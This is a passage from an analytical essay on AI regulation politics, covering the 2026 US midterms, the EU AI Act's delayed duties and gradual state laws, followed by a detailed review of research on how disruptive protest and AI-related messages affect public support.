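White also shows why the industries' own win rates are misleading. A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Analysts disagree about whether AI changed many votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win important races. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though it agrees that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

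Transformer's view seems more likely to be right about the national result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and many of the Republicans whom AI groups supported would have lost in a strong year for Democrats, whatever voters thought of AI. Chow's explanation is more plausible in places where a company planned to build a data centre. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare those places with similar ones where no data centre was planned, and ask voters what influenced them.

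Legislators may act on the election result even if AI had little to do with it. White argues that cryptocurrency groups get much of their influence from politicians' fear of them, and Fairshake is less frightening now that about half its spending has gone to candidates who lost. The new Congress is also less likely to override state laws on the industry's terms, although any strong federal law would still need Trump's signature. None of this shows that voters worried about losing control of AI, so the new majority may pass popular laws that do little about that danger, as Leicht warned.

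### Europe's delayed duties

The European Union passed one comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later.

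Companies and several governments complained that the rules were burdensome and that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the two high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake naked images of real people.

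An amendment delayed much of the AI Act without repealing it. Opponents had two years to argue against the high-risk duties before they were due to begin, and during that time no member of the public had yet benefited from them. The rules for general-purpose models had already started, and the amendment left them largely in place. That difference may have other causes, since the high-risk rules affected many more companies and lacked finished standards. Still, campaigners who accept a distant start date in exchange for votes will probably have to defend the law again before it takes effect. The Illinois audits are in that position now, more than a year before they begin.

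### Is gradual legislation too slow?

Critics of gradualism say that AI is moving too fast for it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will start almost four years later. In the meantime, companies have released many generations of models, and more than 1,000 of their employees have warned that AI research could soon begin to speed itself up. If the employees are right, auditors in 2028 may be checking plans written for much weaker systems.

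The final text of SB 1047 would have started audits in January 2026, so on paper the slower route delayed them by two years. But Newsom had vetoed that text, and refusing every compromise afterwards would not have brought audits in 2026 either. The criticism that gradual law-making is too slow therefore applies most strongly to campaigners who ask for little when they could have got more. Wiener and Bores both asked for a lot and settled for less when a governor insisted.

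Another charge is that weak laws use up political will, because legislators pass one and think they have done enough. So far, states have continued to legislate. California passed two further AI safety laws within a year of SB 53, and New York and Illinois each went further than California had. When he signed the 2026 bills, Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government", as quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). However, public concern about AI was rising during this period and there were several alarming incidents, so the later laws may have passed even though the earlier ones used up some political will. The charge would be more convincing if legislators kept passing transparency laws for years while refusing to consider limits on what companies may release.

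Defenders of gradualism reply that early laws create institutions that make later laws possible. The best example is New York's new office, which can write further rules without a new law each time. The companies it oversees will pay its costs, so it depends less on the state budget. California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. Both states will collect incident reports that nobody outside the companies would otherwise see. Those reports could provide the empirical basis that Newsom said in 2024 was missing from SB 1047.

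Existing rules also make new ones easier to add. SB 53 had already established what a safety plan should contain, and the largest companies were publishing theirs, so Illinois did not have to invent a plan for its auditors to check. DellaVigna's study of American cities found a similar pattern.

Some habits of compliance may be bad, though. Since a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own plan, its lawyers have a reason to make the plan vague. The NYU centre found that several companies already make commitments too loose to audit, such as a statement that they "may" ask outside experts for advice, which a company keeps whether or not it consults anyone. Officials could prevent this by setting minimum standards for the plans, and New York's office may be able to do so under its general power to make rules. The companies would probably fight such standards much harder than they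 fought disclosure, because a regulator who can reject a safety plan has some say over which models they may release.

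## Experiments on how people react to disruptive protest

Industry donors organised against modest AI bills before blockades of AI companies had really begun. Disruptive protest could add another kind of backlash by turning the public against the protesters or their demands. Social scientists have looked for this effect by showing people reports of disruptive protests and asking for their reactions. Most of the experiments concern climate change or animal rights, and a few concern race or abortion. The results show fairly consistently that disruption makes people like the protesters less, but they are mixed on whether it harms the cause.

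### The activist's dilemma

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) studied extreme protest actions, which they define as actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. A hunger strike may not count, because it harms only the striker.

The researchers ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to the psychology site Psyciencia. An earlier version of the research, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, covered three causes: animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to Donald Trump. The published version also included conservative causes such as opposition to abortion. According to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, participants in the early experiments read an article or watched a video about either a moderate or an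 extreme protest. They then rated how extreme the protest was and how much they identified with and supported the movement.

In all six experiments, people who learned about more extreme actions supported the movement less. In five of the six, their negative reactions also reduced their support for the movement's central cause. Both effects were largely independent of people's politics and their earlier views on the issue, so a disruptive group can lose support even among its natural sympathisers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes two examples. Conservatives supported the anti-abortion movement less after reading that activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals supported anti-Trump demonstrators less after reading that the demonstrators had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally.

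The researchers attribute the loss of support to weaker identification, meaning that observers feel they have less in common with the protesters. In the last three experiments, observers judged the extreme action immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less. The statistics fit that order but can't rule out others. Some people may have disliked the movement first and then judged its actions immoral.

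The same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions but reduce popular support. Many activists seem not to see this dilemma. The researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action. Most expected it to increase popular support. Faunalytics adds that the activists who were surest of winning attention did not also expect to win converts, so some may have knowingly accepted this trade-off.

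Willer has suggested two ways to ease the dilemma. Protesters could hold signs explaining why the matter is urgent, so that onlookers are less likely to think them simply immoral. A new movement could also use extreme actions to get noticed and then switch to moderate ones. The second idea might appeal to AI campaigners, whose movement is young, but it depends on people forgetting the early actions once the movement changes its methods.

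Disruption may also win sympathy for its target. In a 2018 experiment, Willer, Feinberg and the sociologist Brent Simpson had people read about a clash between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists used violence, readers supported them less and supported the white nationalists more. If violence can increase support for white nationalists, it could presumably do the same for an AI company whose staff had been attacked. Most later experiments did not measure attitudes toward the target.

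### What a radical group does for a moderate one

A radical group that loses support could still help its moderate allies by making them look reasonable, or harm them by association. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities with 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change.

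Each participant first read about one of four versions of a protest group, which had either peaceful or radical tactics and either moderate or radical demands. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate demand was for better conditions on factory farms, and the radical demand was for people to stop using animals altogether. The peaceful tactics were marches and teach-ins. The radical tactics were blocking traffic, covering delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

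Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, or about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Radical demands reduced support even more, by about 1.1 standard deviations.

The first group's radical tactics raised average support for the second, more moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25, or about 0.14 standard deviations. In the climate experiment, where the radicals had damaged company property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars, support for the moderates rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a gain of about the same size. People also became slightly more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. They saw the moderates as less radical than they otherwise would have, and identified with them more.

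In the animal rights experiment, at least, the radicals lost more than three times as much support as the moderates gained. A movement benefits overall only if support for the moderates matters much more than support for the radicals, for example because the moderates are the ones officials will meet.

Radical demands, by contrast, did not increase support for the moderate group in either experiment, though they slightly increased identification with it in the first. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what a group has done than to its mission statement. If so, one group's call for a ban on superintelligence will not by itself make another group's request for audits look moderate. This casts some doubt on the idea that California's ambitious SB 1047 made the narrower SB 53 easier to accept. But legislators had to read and vote on both bills, and probably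 compared them more carefully than survey participants compare two protest groups.

The researchers also asked about the wider cause, including support for climate policies and willingness to eat less meat. Radical tactics made no detectable difference to these answers. This conflicts with *The activist's dilemma*, where support for the cause usually fell. One possible reason is that everyone in the later experiments also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that people can care about animals without using radical tactics.

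Simpson and colleagues point out that their method favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, while the contrast was fresh. After several weeks, they might have remembered only that activists for this cause were violent. Also, nobody in the experiment claimed that the two groups were secretly the same, as opponents of a real movement might. That matters in AI safety, where groups share funders and Leicht doubts that outsiders can tell them apart.

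*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports less consistent results from two similar experiments. In the first, 485 people in Britain read a made-up news article about two groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less plant-based food. Support for the main, peaceful group was higher when the second group's demonstration had injured a security guard than when both groups were peaceful. In the second, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. The moderates did not clearly gain support overall, and the comparison mainly reduced support for the radicals.

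Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* points out that the American article presented the two groups as former allies that had split, while the British one did not. This may explain the difference, since readers may have given the moderates less credit for restraint if they knew the moderates had recently belonged to the same organisation as people who burned or smashed things. But the two experiments also differed in country, issue and type of violence, so this is only a guess.

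All of these radical groups were more violent than most AI protesters have been. A sit-in outside an office might contrast less with what moderates do and so help them less, although it would also harm the radicals less.

### Climate protests and the climate cause

Climate researchers have tested milder disruption. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, published in the Journal of Environmental Psychology. The first involved 178 Australian psychology students, and the second involved 511 people chosen to match Britain's political make-up. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists also spray-painted the building.

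In both experiments, readers thought the activists who had blockaded the building were more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. In the second, which asked more detailed questions, people who had read about the blockade also became slightly more concerned about climate change and slightly more willing to act on it than those who had read about the rally. Nylund's team found no sign of lower support for the wider climate movement.

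Nylund suggests that people may separate activists from their cause more easily when the cause is climate change, because so many already accept that it is urgent. If the danger AI protesters warn about is less familiar, the public may know the cause mainly through them, and dislike of the protesters could more easily spread to the cause. But in many polls most people already support regulating AI, so they may not need activists to form an opinion of it.

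The experiments also varied the target, with half the protests at a fossil fuel company's headquarters and the others at a shopping centre or department store. Nylund's team had expected readers to judge the activists differently for disrupting the company, but readers did not. Perhaps they saw the company's employees as ordinary people trying to get to work. AI protesters who block an office instead of a road may therefore get less credit than they expect for targeting the responsible party.

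The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics reduce support for climate policies as well as for the movement. The research was prompted by protests such as museum vandalism and roadblocks in Europe.

The most realistic of these studies used real news articles. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Clara Vandeweerdt, describes the preliminary results. Her team collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years. They drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a higher chance, and showed each to about 26 people. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who were shown no article. Most of the articles were about Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads and throwing soup at a painting's protective glass.

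The share of people who named the environment as one of Britain's top problems was 13% among those who had read nothing, and 13 points higher among readers. Average support for three environmental policies, such as ending sales of new petrol cars by 2035, was 47% without an article and 3 points higher with one. But the share who called themselves environmentalists was 5 points lower than the 54% among non-readers. Concern about climate change and plans to act on it did not measurably change. (Vandeweerdt writes "%" for all of these differences, but they are almost certainly percentage points, because a sample of this size could not have detected such small relative changes.)

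The rise in attention is the largest effect but probably the least interesting, because people who have just read about the environment will naturally mention it. The rise in policy support matters more but is small. A three-point gap between groups of this size would normally fall within the margin of error, so the result must depend on a finer measure or some statistical adjustment. Readers also identified less as environmentalists, which fits *The activist's dilemma*. Vandeweerdt's team suspect that many of them meant they were not like the environmentalists who protested, which would hurt the protesters without reducing support for their policies.

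The team lean towards thinking the activism helped overall, because policy support affects decisions more directly than identity does. They asked twelve colleagues which result was more important. Six leaned towards policy support, one leaned towards identity, and five thought it too uncertain to say. The researchers note that British attitudes to the environment worsened over the same two years, so if the protests helped, other factors outweighed their effect.

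### Animal rights and real money

The evidence of harm to the cause is stronger for animal rights protests. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes an experiment with 4,757 people who cared more than average about animals. Disruptive protests seemed to worsen their attitudes towards animals and reduce their support for changing how society treats animals and their willingness to help. Blockades of KFC drive-throughs were among the least effective tactics. The researchers expect that a representative sample would have reacted more negatively.

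Animal rights campaigners ask people to change what they eat, while most climate protesters ask governments and companies to act. People may find it easier to reject a demand on themselves if they can find fault with whoever is making it. Campaigners for AI regulation are more like climate protesters because they ask very little of most members of the public, while campaigners who asked people to give up chatbots would be more like animal rights campaigners.

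People can also say they support a cause without giving anything up for it. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) therefore measured donations. Participants in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. Before deciding how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity, the 1,907 people in the final sample read a news-style report about climate activists. The report described either moderate or radical behaviour, in either neutral or negative language.

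Readers rated the radical behaviour much less acceptable than the moderate behaviour (42 out of 100 compared with 58) and less effective. Yet they gave an average of 20.9% of their earnings after reading about radical behaviour, compared with 22.1% after reading about moderate behaviour. The difference is about two pence for someone who earned the full £2, and chance could easily explain it. The true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly four percentage points to a small gain, so modest harm is possible but large harm is unlikely.

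The tone of the report may have mattered more. Readers of a negative report gave 2.6 points less than readers of a neutral one, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Activists can't choose how a newspaper describes their tactics, but some tactics make a hostile description more likely.

### Tests of messages about AI

None of the protest experiments above concerned AI. Social Change Lab wrote in a funding proposal on the donation site Manifund that virtually no empirical research exists on how to mobilise people around AI governance. This is plausible, though the group was asking for money to do such research. Its proposed experiments would compare warnings about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance and extinction, so even they would not compare protest tactics.

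The largest relevant experiment tested political messages. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

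Participants then said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the statements, or decline to sign any. Among those who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

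| Statement | Wants intervention | Would sign any petition | Would sign the optimistic petition | Would sign the balanced petition | Would sign the pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6* | −3.0* | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3* |
| Balanced | +4.0* | −3.5* | −3.4* | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7* | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", overstates the findings. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what an AI protester would say, had no clear effect. Its true effect on willingness to sign could be anything from a fall of nearly two points to a rise of just over three.

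The balanced statement also reduced signatures mainly by making people less likely to sign the optimistic petition, which asked for policies to promote AI. Campaigners for regulation would not count that as a loss. Only the optimistic statement clearly reduced support for the petition to protect workers, as one would expect from a reassuring message.

The pessimistic statement therefore persuaded some people that the government should act, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to act themselves. People over 65 may be an exception, as their willingness to sign a petition rose by 6.7 points after the pessimistic statement. But the researchers examined many subgroups, and some will show large effects by chance. The pessimistic statement left people more supportive of taxing robots than the optimistic one did, but the two statements raised support for redistribution and for constraints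 on big technology companies by similar amounts.

Stated willingness to sign was a weak measure. Nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did when given a link to the petition at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

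The survey is also two years old, and its statements were about jobs and wages, not extinction. When Battiston and colleagues ran it, the main parties in all three countries rarely mentioned AI. By the 2026 US midterms, candidates were campaigning on AI, so the first half of the paper's title no longer describes the United States well.

The Seismic Foundation tested shorter messages on a wider range of dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, closely followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

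This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't rate them all highly. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no message, so they could not tell whether any of the messages moves people to act. Battiston's pessimistic statement was about jobs, the theme that ranked highest, and it did not measurably increase willingness to sign a petition. Seismic's own focus groups may explain this, as people cared a great deal about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and did not connect it with politics.

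Wording also mattered. One of the three messages on mental health, in which a user recalls that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. There were also only three messages on extinction, so a better-written one might have done better. Still, extinction ranked low across many groups, which fits other polls, so campaigners who lead with it will probably reach a smaller audience than those who lead with jobs or children. Campaigners who lead with jobs or children would face Leicht's problem that their larger audience may want laws that do little about extinction.

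### From one article to months of coverage

These experiments can show how an article affects its readers, but the researchers make sure that every participant reads it. Outside the experiment, a march may get two paragraphs on an inside page, while a blockade leads the evening news. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments like those in *The activist's dilemma* remove this difference in coverage, which is the main reason for using disruptive tactics.

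A hypothetical example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose 100,000 people read about a march, which raises their support for an AI law by two percentage points and adds 2,000 supporters. Three million people read about a blockade, which raises their support by only half a point but adds 15,000 supporters. An experiment comparing the two articles would find the march four times as persuasive, even though the blockade added more supporters.

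But if reading about the blockade *lowers* support by half a point, the same publicity loses the law 15,000 supporters, and more coverage reduces support further. To know which case applies, researchers have to compare people who read about the blockade with people who read nothing. *The activist's dilemma* and Nylund's experiments compared extreme protest with moderate protest, so they can't show which case applies. Vandeweerdt's team made that comparison and found a small gain in support for policies. Their result is therefore the most useful for judging a real campaign, although it concerns one country and a cause that nearly everyone had already heard of.

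Nobody knows how these small effects add up. Vandeweerdt suggests that the effects of individual articles might accumulate or might fade at once. Social Change Lab reports separate research in which the backlash against disruptive animal rights protests did not last, but thinks that repeating an unpopular kind of protest could compound the harm. Battiston and colleagues went back to 2,991 of their participants about two months later and found that the statements' effects on policy views had disappeared. However, the participants had read only one statement, and the United States had elected a new president in the meantime. Someone who sees a story about AI protesters every week for a year might react quite differently, either getting used to the protesters or growing tired of them.

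Survey answers may also differ from behavior, as *Do Protests Work?*, a review of research on protest, warns. Participants in Battiston's survey were far more willing to promise a signature than to give one. In Bechtoldt's experiment, people disapproved of the radical activists but gave almost as much money to the cause. If that pattern is common, surveys exaggerate both the support a message wins and the support a disruptive protest loses.

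Experiments that use invented articles also leave out how other people respond to a protest. Police may arrest protesters roughly, which can win the protesters sympathy even if their tactics were unpopular. Moderate groups may condemn them, which would sharpen the contrast that Simpson and colleagues found. An AI company may describe a peaceful sit-in as a threat to its staff, or offer concessions that make the protesters look right. To measure the combined effect of a protest and these responses, researchers have to poll the public around the time of real protests.

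## Studies of public opinion before and after real protests

Protesters tend to gather where many people already agree with them, which makes the effect of a real protest hard to measure. If a town holds a large rally and later votes for the party the protesters support, the rally may have changed minds, or the town's existing opinions may have produced both the crowd and the votes. To separate these explanations, several researchers have used rain as a natural experiment, because rain shrinks crowds for reasons unrelated to local politics.

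### Rain and the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held rallies against taxes and government spending in more than 500 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. The organisers had picked the date in advance and couldn't move it to avoid bad weather. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, estimated the effect of the rallies in four steps:

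1. They sorted 2,758 counties by whether at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day. They also allowed for how often it usually rains in each county in April, so that they weren't simply comparing wet regions with dry ones.
2. They measured how much rain reduced attendance. On average 0.161% of a county's population attended a rally, and rain lowered this by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
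3. They measured how the same rain affected the congressional elections of November 2010. Where it had rained, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 points lower.
4. They divided the change in votes by the change in attendance. By their estimate, each missing protester cost the Republicans about 12.6 votes.

That last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. Counties with dry weather had 13% more local Tea Party organisers by July 2010 and about twice the attendance at the next year's rallies, so the original rallies probably worked mainly by recruiting people who went on to campaign, rather than by each protester converting a dozen neighbours. Local newspapers also ran more articles about the movement in the week of a dry rally. A year and a half later, people in dry districts were about six points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly,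 a large difference when only 12% of everyone surveyed did so.

About as many people voted Democratic in dry counties as in rainy ones, so the rallies don't seem to have provoked a backlash at the polls. But they were lawful and disrupted very little, so this result is better evidence about marches than about blockades.

### Doubts about rain

The division in the last step is valid only if rain affected votes solely by keeping people away from rallies. Gelman (2017) questioned the study in *protests affect policy*. A reader took the worry to be that rainy places might differ politically from dry ones, and replied that researchers can adjust for a place's usual rainfall, which Madestam and colleagues had done. They also checked whether rain on the day of the rallies "predicted" the 2008 election, which had already taken place, and found that it did not.

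*Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2025) raises a broader objection, that weather affects so many things that its other effects could often overturn published results. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible violations of the assumption that weather acts through only one route. The objection is stronger for some studies than for others. A wet season can change an election by ruining a harvest, but it is harder to see how rain on one Wednesday in April could change an election 19 months later, except through the rallies. Rain may also have made the rallies shorter and gloomier for those who did attend. If so, the figure of 12.6 votes per protester is too high, although a successful rally still mattered.

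Storms also cover many neighbouring counties at once, so the 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than 2,758 independent observations would. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed with simulated data that if the outcome also varies by region, standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the analysis with rain on days when nobody protested. Storms on those days were just as large, so if they also seem to change votes, something is wrong with the method. Madestam and colleagues tried this with hundreds of other April days, and according to *Do Protests Work?*, rain on the real protest date had a larger effect than rain on almost all of them.

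*Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, did worse on the same test. It concludes that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests increased the Democratic share of the presidential vote. But *Do Protests Work?* examined an earlier version and found that rain in six of nine periods outside the main protests also appeared to change votes, including a period one month before the protests began. The researchers had suggested that a rainy June often follows a rainy April or May, which may be part of the explanation. The published version adds comparisons that don't depend on rain, so its conclusion may still be right.

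### Violent and nonviolent civil rights protest

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. Wasow found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by about 1.5 to 7.9 points.

The largest estimates of the effect of violence come from the rainfall method. In the weeks after Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, nearly all in the first week. Rain that week made violence less likely. Wasow estimated that in counties that were at least 90% white, violent protest nearby lowered the Democratic vote that November by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain just before the assassination, or later in April when the violence had mostly ended, had no clear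 relationship with the vote.

Wasow's evidence on nonviolent protest is weaker than his evidence on violent protest, because he didn't use rainfall to isolate its effect. He compared counties near a protest with similar counties farther away, and the two groups may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. The estimates for violence also vary widely. Simpler comparisons of counties after King's assassination put the Democratic loss at under two points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

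Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations. That figure overstates how confident anyone can be about the outcome, because Wasow assumed that violence had reduced the Democrats' vote share by about two percentage points in the affected counties and allowed for little error in that estimate.

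News coverage may explain why nonviolent and violent protests had opposite effects. Nonviolent protests, especially those where police or white vigilantes attacked the marchers, put civil rights on the front pages. In December 1962 about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem, but by mid-1963, after a wave of protests, 48% did. When protesters were violent, newspapers wrote about riots and readers grew more worried about crime and disorder, which helped the protesters' opponents.

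The political scientist Ryan Enos told SSIR, a magazine on social change, that racial attitudes were very different in the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than any recent ones. The size of Wasow's effects is therefore a poor guide to how much a broken office window would change support for an AI law.

### Just Stop Oil and Insulate Britain

Social Change Lab has done the most detailed surveys of real protests that were disruptive but nonviolent. The group is broadly sympathetic to the movements it studies. Its founder argued in *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, published by Waging Nonviolence, that radical activists usually don't mind being unpopular, because their popularity doesn't seem to affect support for their cause. But the group registers its analyses in advance, publishes its data, and has reported results that the protesters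 won't have liked.

Its first surveys of this kind were about Just Stop Oil, which wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In April 2022 the group's supporters blockaded refineries and oil depots. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support* reports three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, carried out on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April. In the last survey, 56% of people opposed the protests and only 18% supported them. Yet average support for Just Stop Oil's demands was 4.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.61 before the protests. The confidence interval includes only tiny losses of support, up to about 0.03 standard deviations.

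This was not a severe test, because the war in Ukraine was dominating the news. Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at only 3% of the peak for Extinction Rebellion. The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but this could be chance, since the researchers tested several outcomes.

That November, Just Stop Oil's supporters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over five days. This time Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after, so the researchers could see whose views had changed. They also asked about Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

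The table's last column shows how much each answer changed, on average, for every extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if there were no real link.

| Average score | Before | After | Link with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 (p = 0.004) |
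| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 (p = 0.007) |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (p = 0.19) |

People who became more aware of the radical group warmed slightly to the moderate one, as the theory of a positive radical flank effect predicts. Support for policy rose by a larger amount, but this rise was not concentrated among those people. Social Change Lab attributes it mostly to COP27, the United Nations climate summit held during the same fortnight.

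The summit might also explain the goodwill towards Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that support for Friends of the Earth rose specifically among people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil, while support for policies did not. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who started following environmental news that week would have heard more about both groups, and the first survey had already prompted everyone to compare them.

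The effect was also small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If the estimates in the last column are in the same units as the scores, that increase accounts for about a third of Friends of the Earth's gain, or 0.02 to 0.03 points.

There is much less evidence on Insulate Britain, whose supporters had blocked the M25 and other roads a year earlier. Polls after the roadblocks found that many people expected them to increase opposition to the group's aims. But those people were guessing how others would react, and the April 2022 surveys show that people can dislike a protest without turning against its demands.

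The roadblocks did clearer harm in Parliament. The founder of Social Change Lab acknowledges that disruption by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain led to a new law with harsher penalties for protesters. The government had introduced the bill before Insulate Britain's first roadblock, but it later toughened the penalty for obstructing a highway. Surveys about climate policy would not detect this kind of harm. The same penalties will also apply to protesters in other movements, including future AI campaigners in Britain.

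### The Grand National

On 15 April 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed the public before and after. People who had heard more about the protest thought more about animal welfare, but they became less likely to agree that society's relationship with animals is broken or that society should change how it treats animals used for entertainment. They also thought worse of vegans. Animal Rising had asked the researchers to measure several of these attitudes because it hoped to improve them.

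Meanwhile, more than 400 articles mentioned the group in a single day, its representatives gave over 60 interviews, and donations and offers to join future protests rose sharply. A campaigner who looked only at those figures would have considered the day a great success.

The damage extended to attitudes about animals as well as the group's image, so it meets the strict definition of backlash, at least for a while. The surveys captured only the immediate effect, and Social Change Lab planned follow-up studies to see whether it would last. The survey design has the same weakness as the motorway study's. People choose how closely they follow a protest, and those who were already annoyed by animal activists may have paid more attention to this one.

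News coverage may have contributed. Compared with people who heard about the protest from the BBC, those who heard from the broadcaster ITV supported Animal Rising less, while those who heard from *The Guardian*, social media or friends supported it more. Rogers and colleagues allowed for political views and existing attitudes to animals, but people may still have chosen news sources that matched opinions the survey didn't measure.

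### What reviews of many protests find

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may be unusually effective. The review *Do Protests Work?* pooled three natural experiments on nonviolent protests: the Tea Party rallies, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970. On average, the protests raised support by about 1.6 percentage points. When the reviewer added Wasow's data on violent protests, the average fell to 1.1 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The reviewer, who discloses a donation to PauseAI US, still thinks it 90% likely that protests work in some contexts.

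Two of the studies make the pooled figure less reliable than it looks. The Earth Day study didn't measure votes, so the reviewer used survey answers instead. In the Women's March study, rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. This flexibility makes a false result more likely.

Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, used a database of nearly all American protests from 2017 to 2022 rather than picking famous successes. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the environment. The protests produced a lot of activity online but had minimal effects on policy views, voting and legislation. In an earlier version of the paper, they called most of the effects on opinion and voting "precise null effects", meaning the data were good enough to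 rule out large ones.

The exception was the wave of protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, which increased support for the Democrats and led legislators to make more proposals on racial issues. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that protests which break rules achieve more than orderly ones. One exception can't establish that, since those protests were also far larger than most and followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video. The study has better support for its other main conclusion, that protests generally did not cause a political backlash unless they turned violent.

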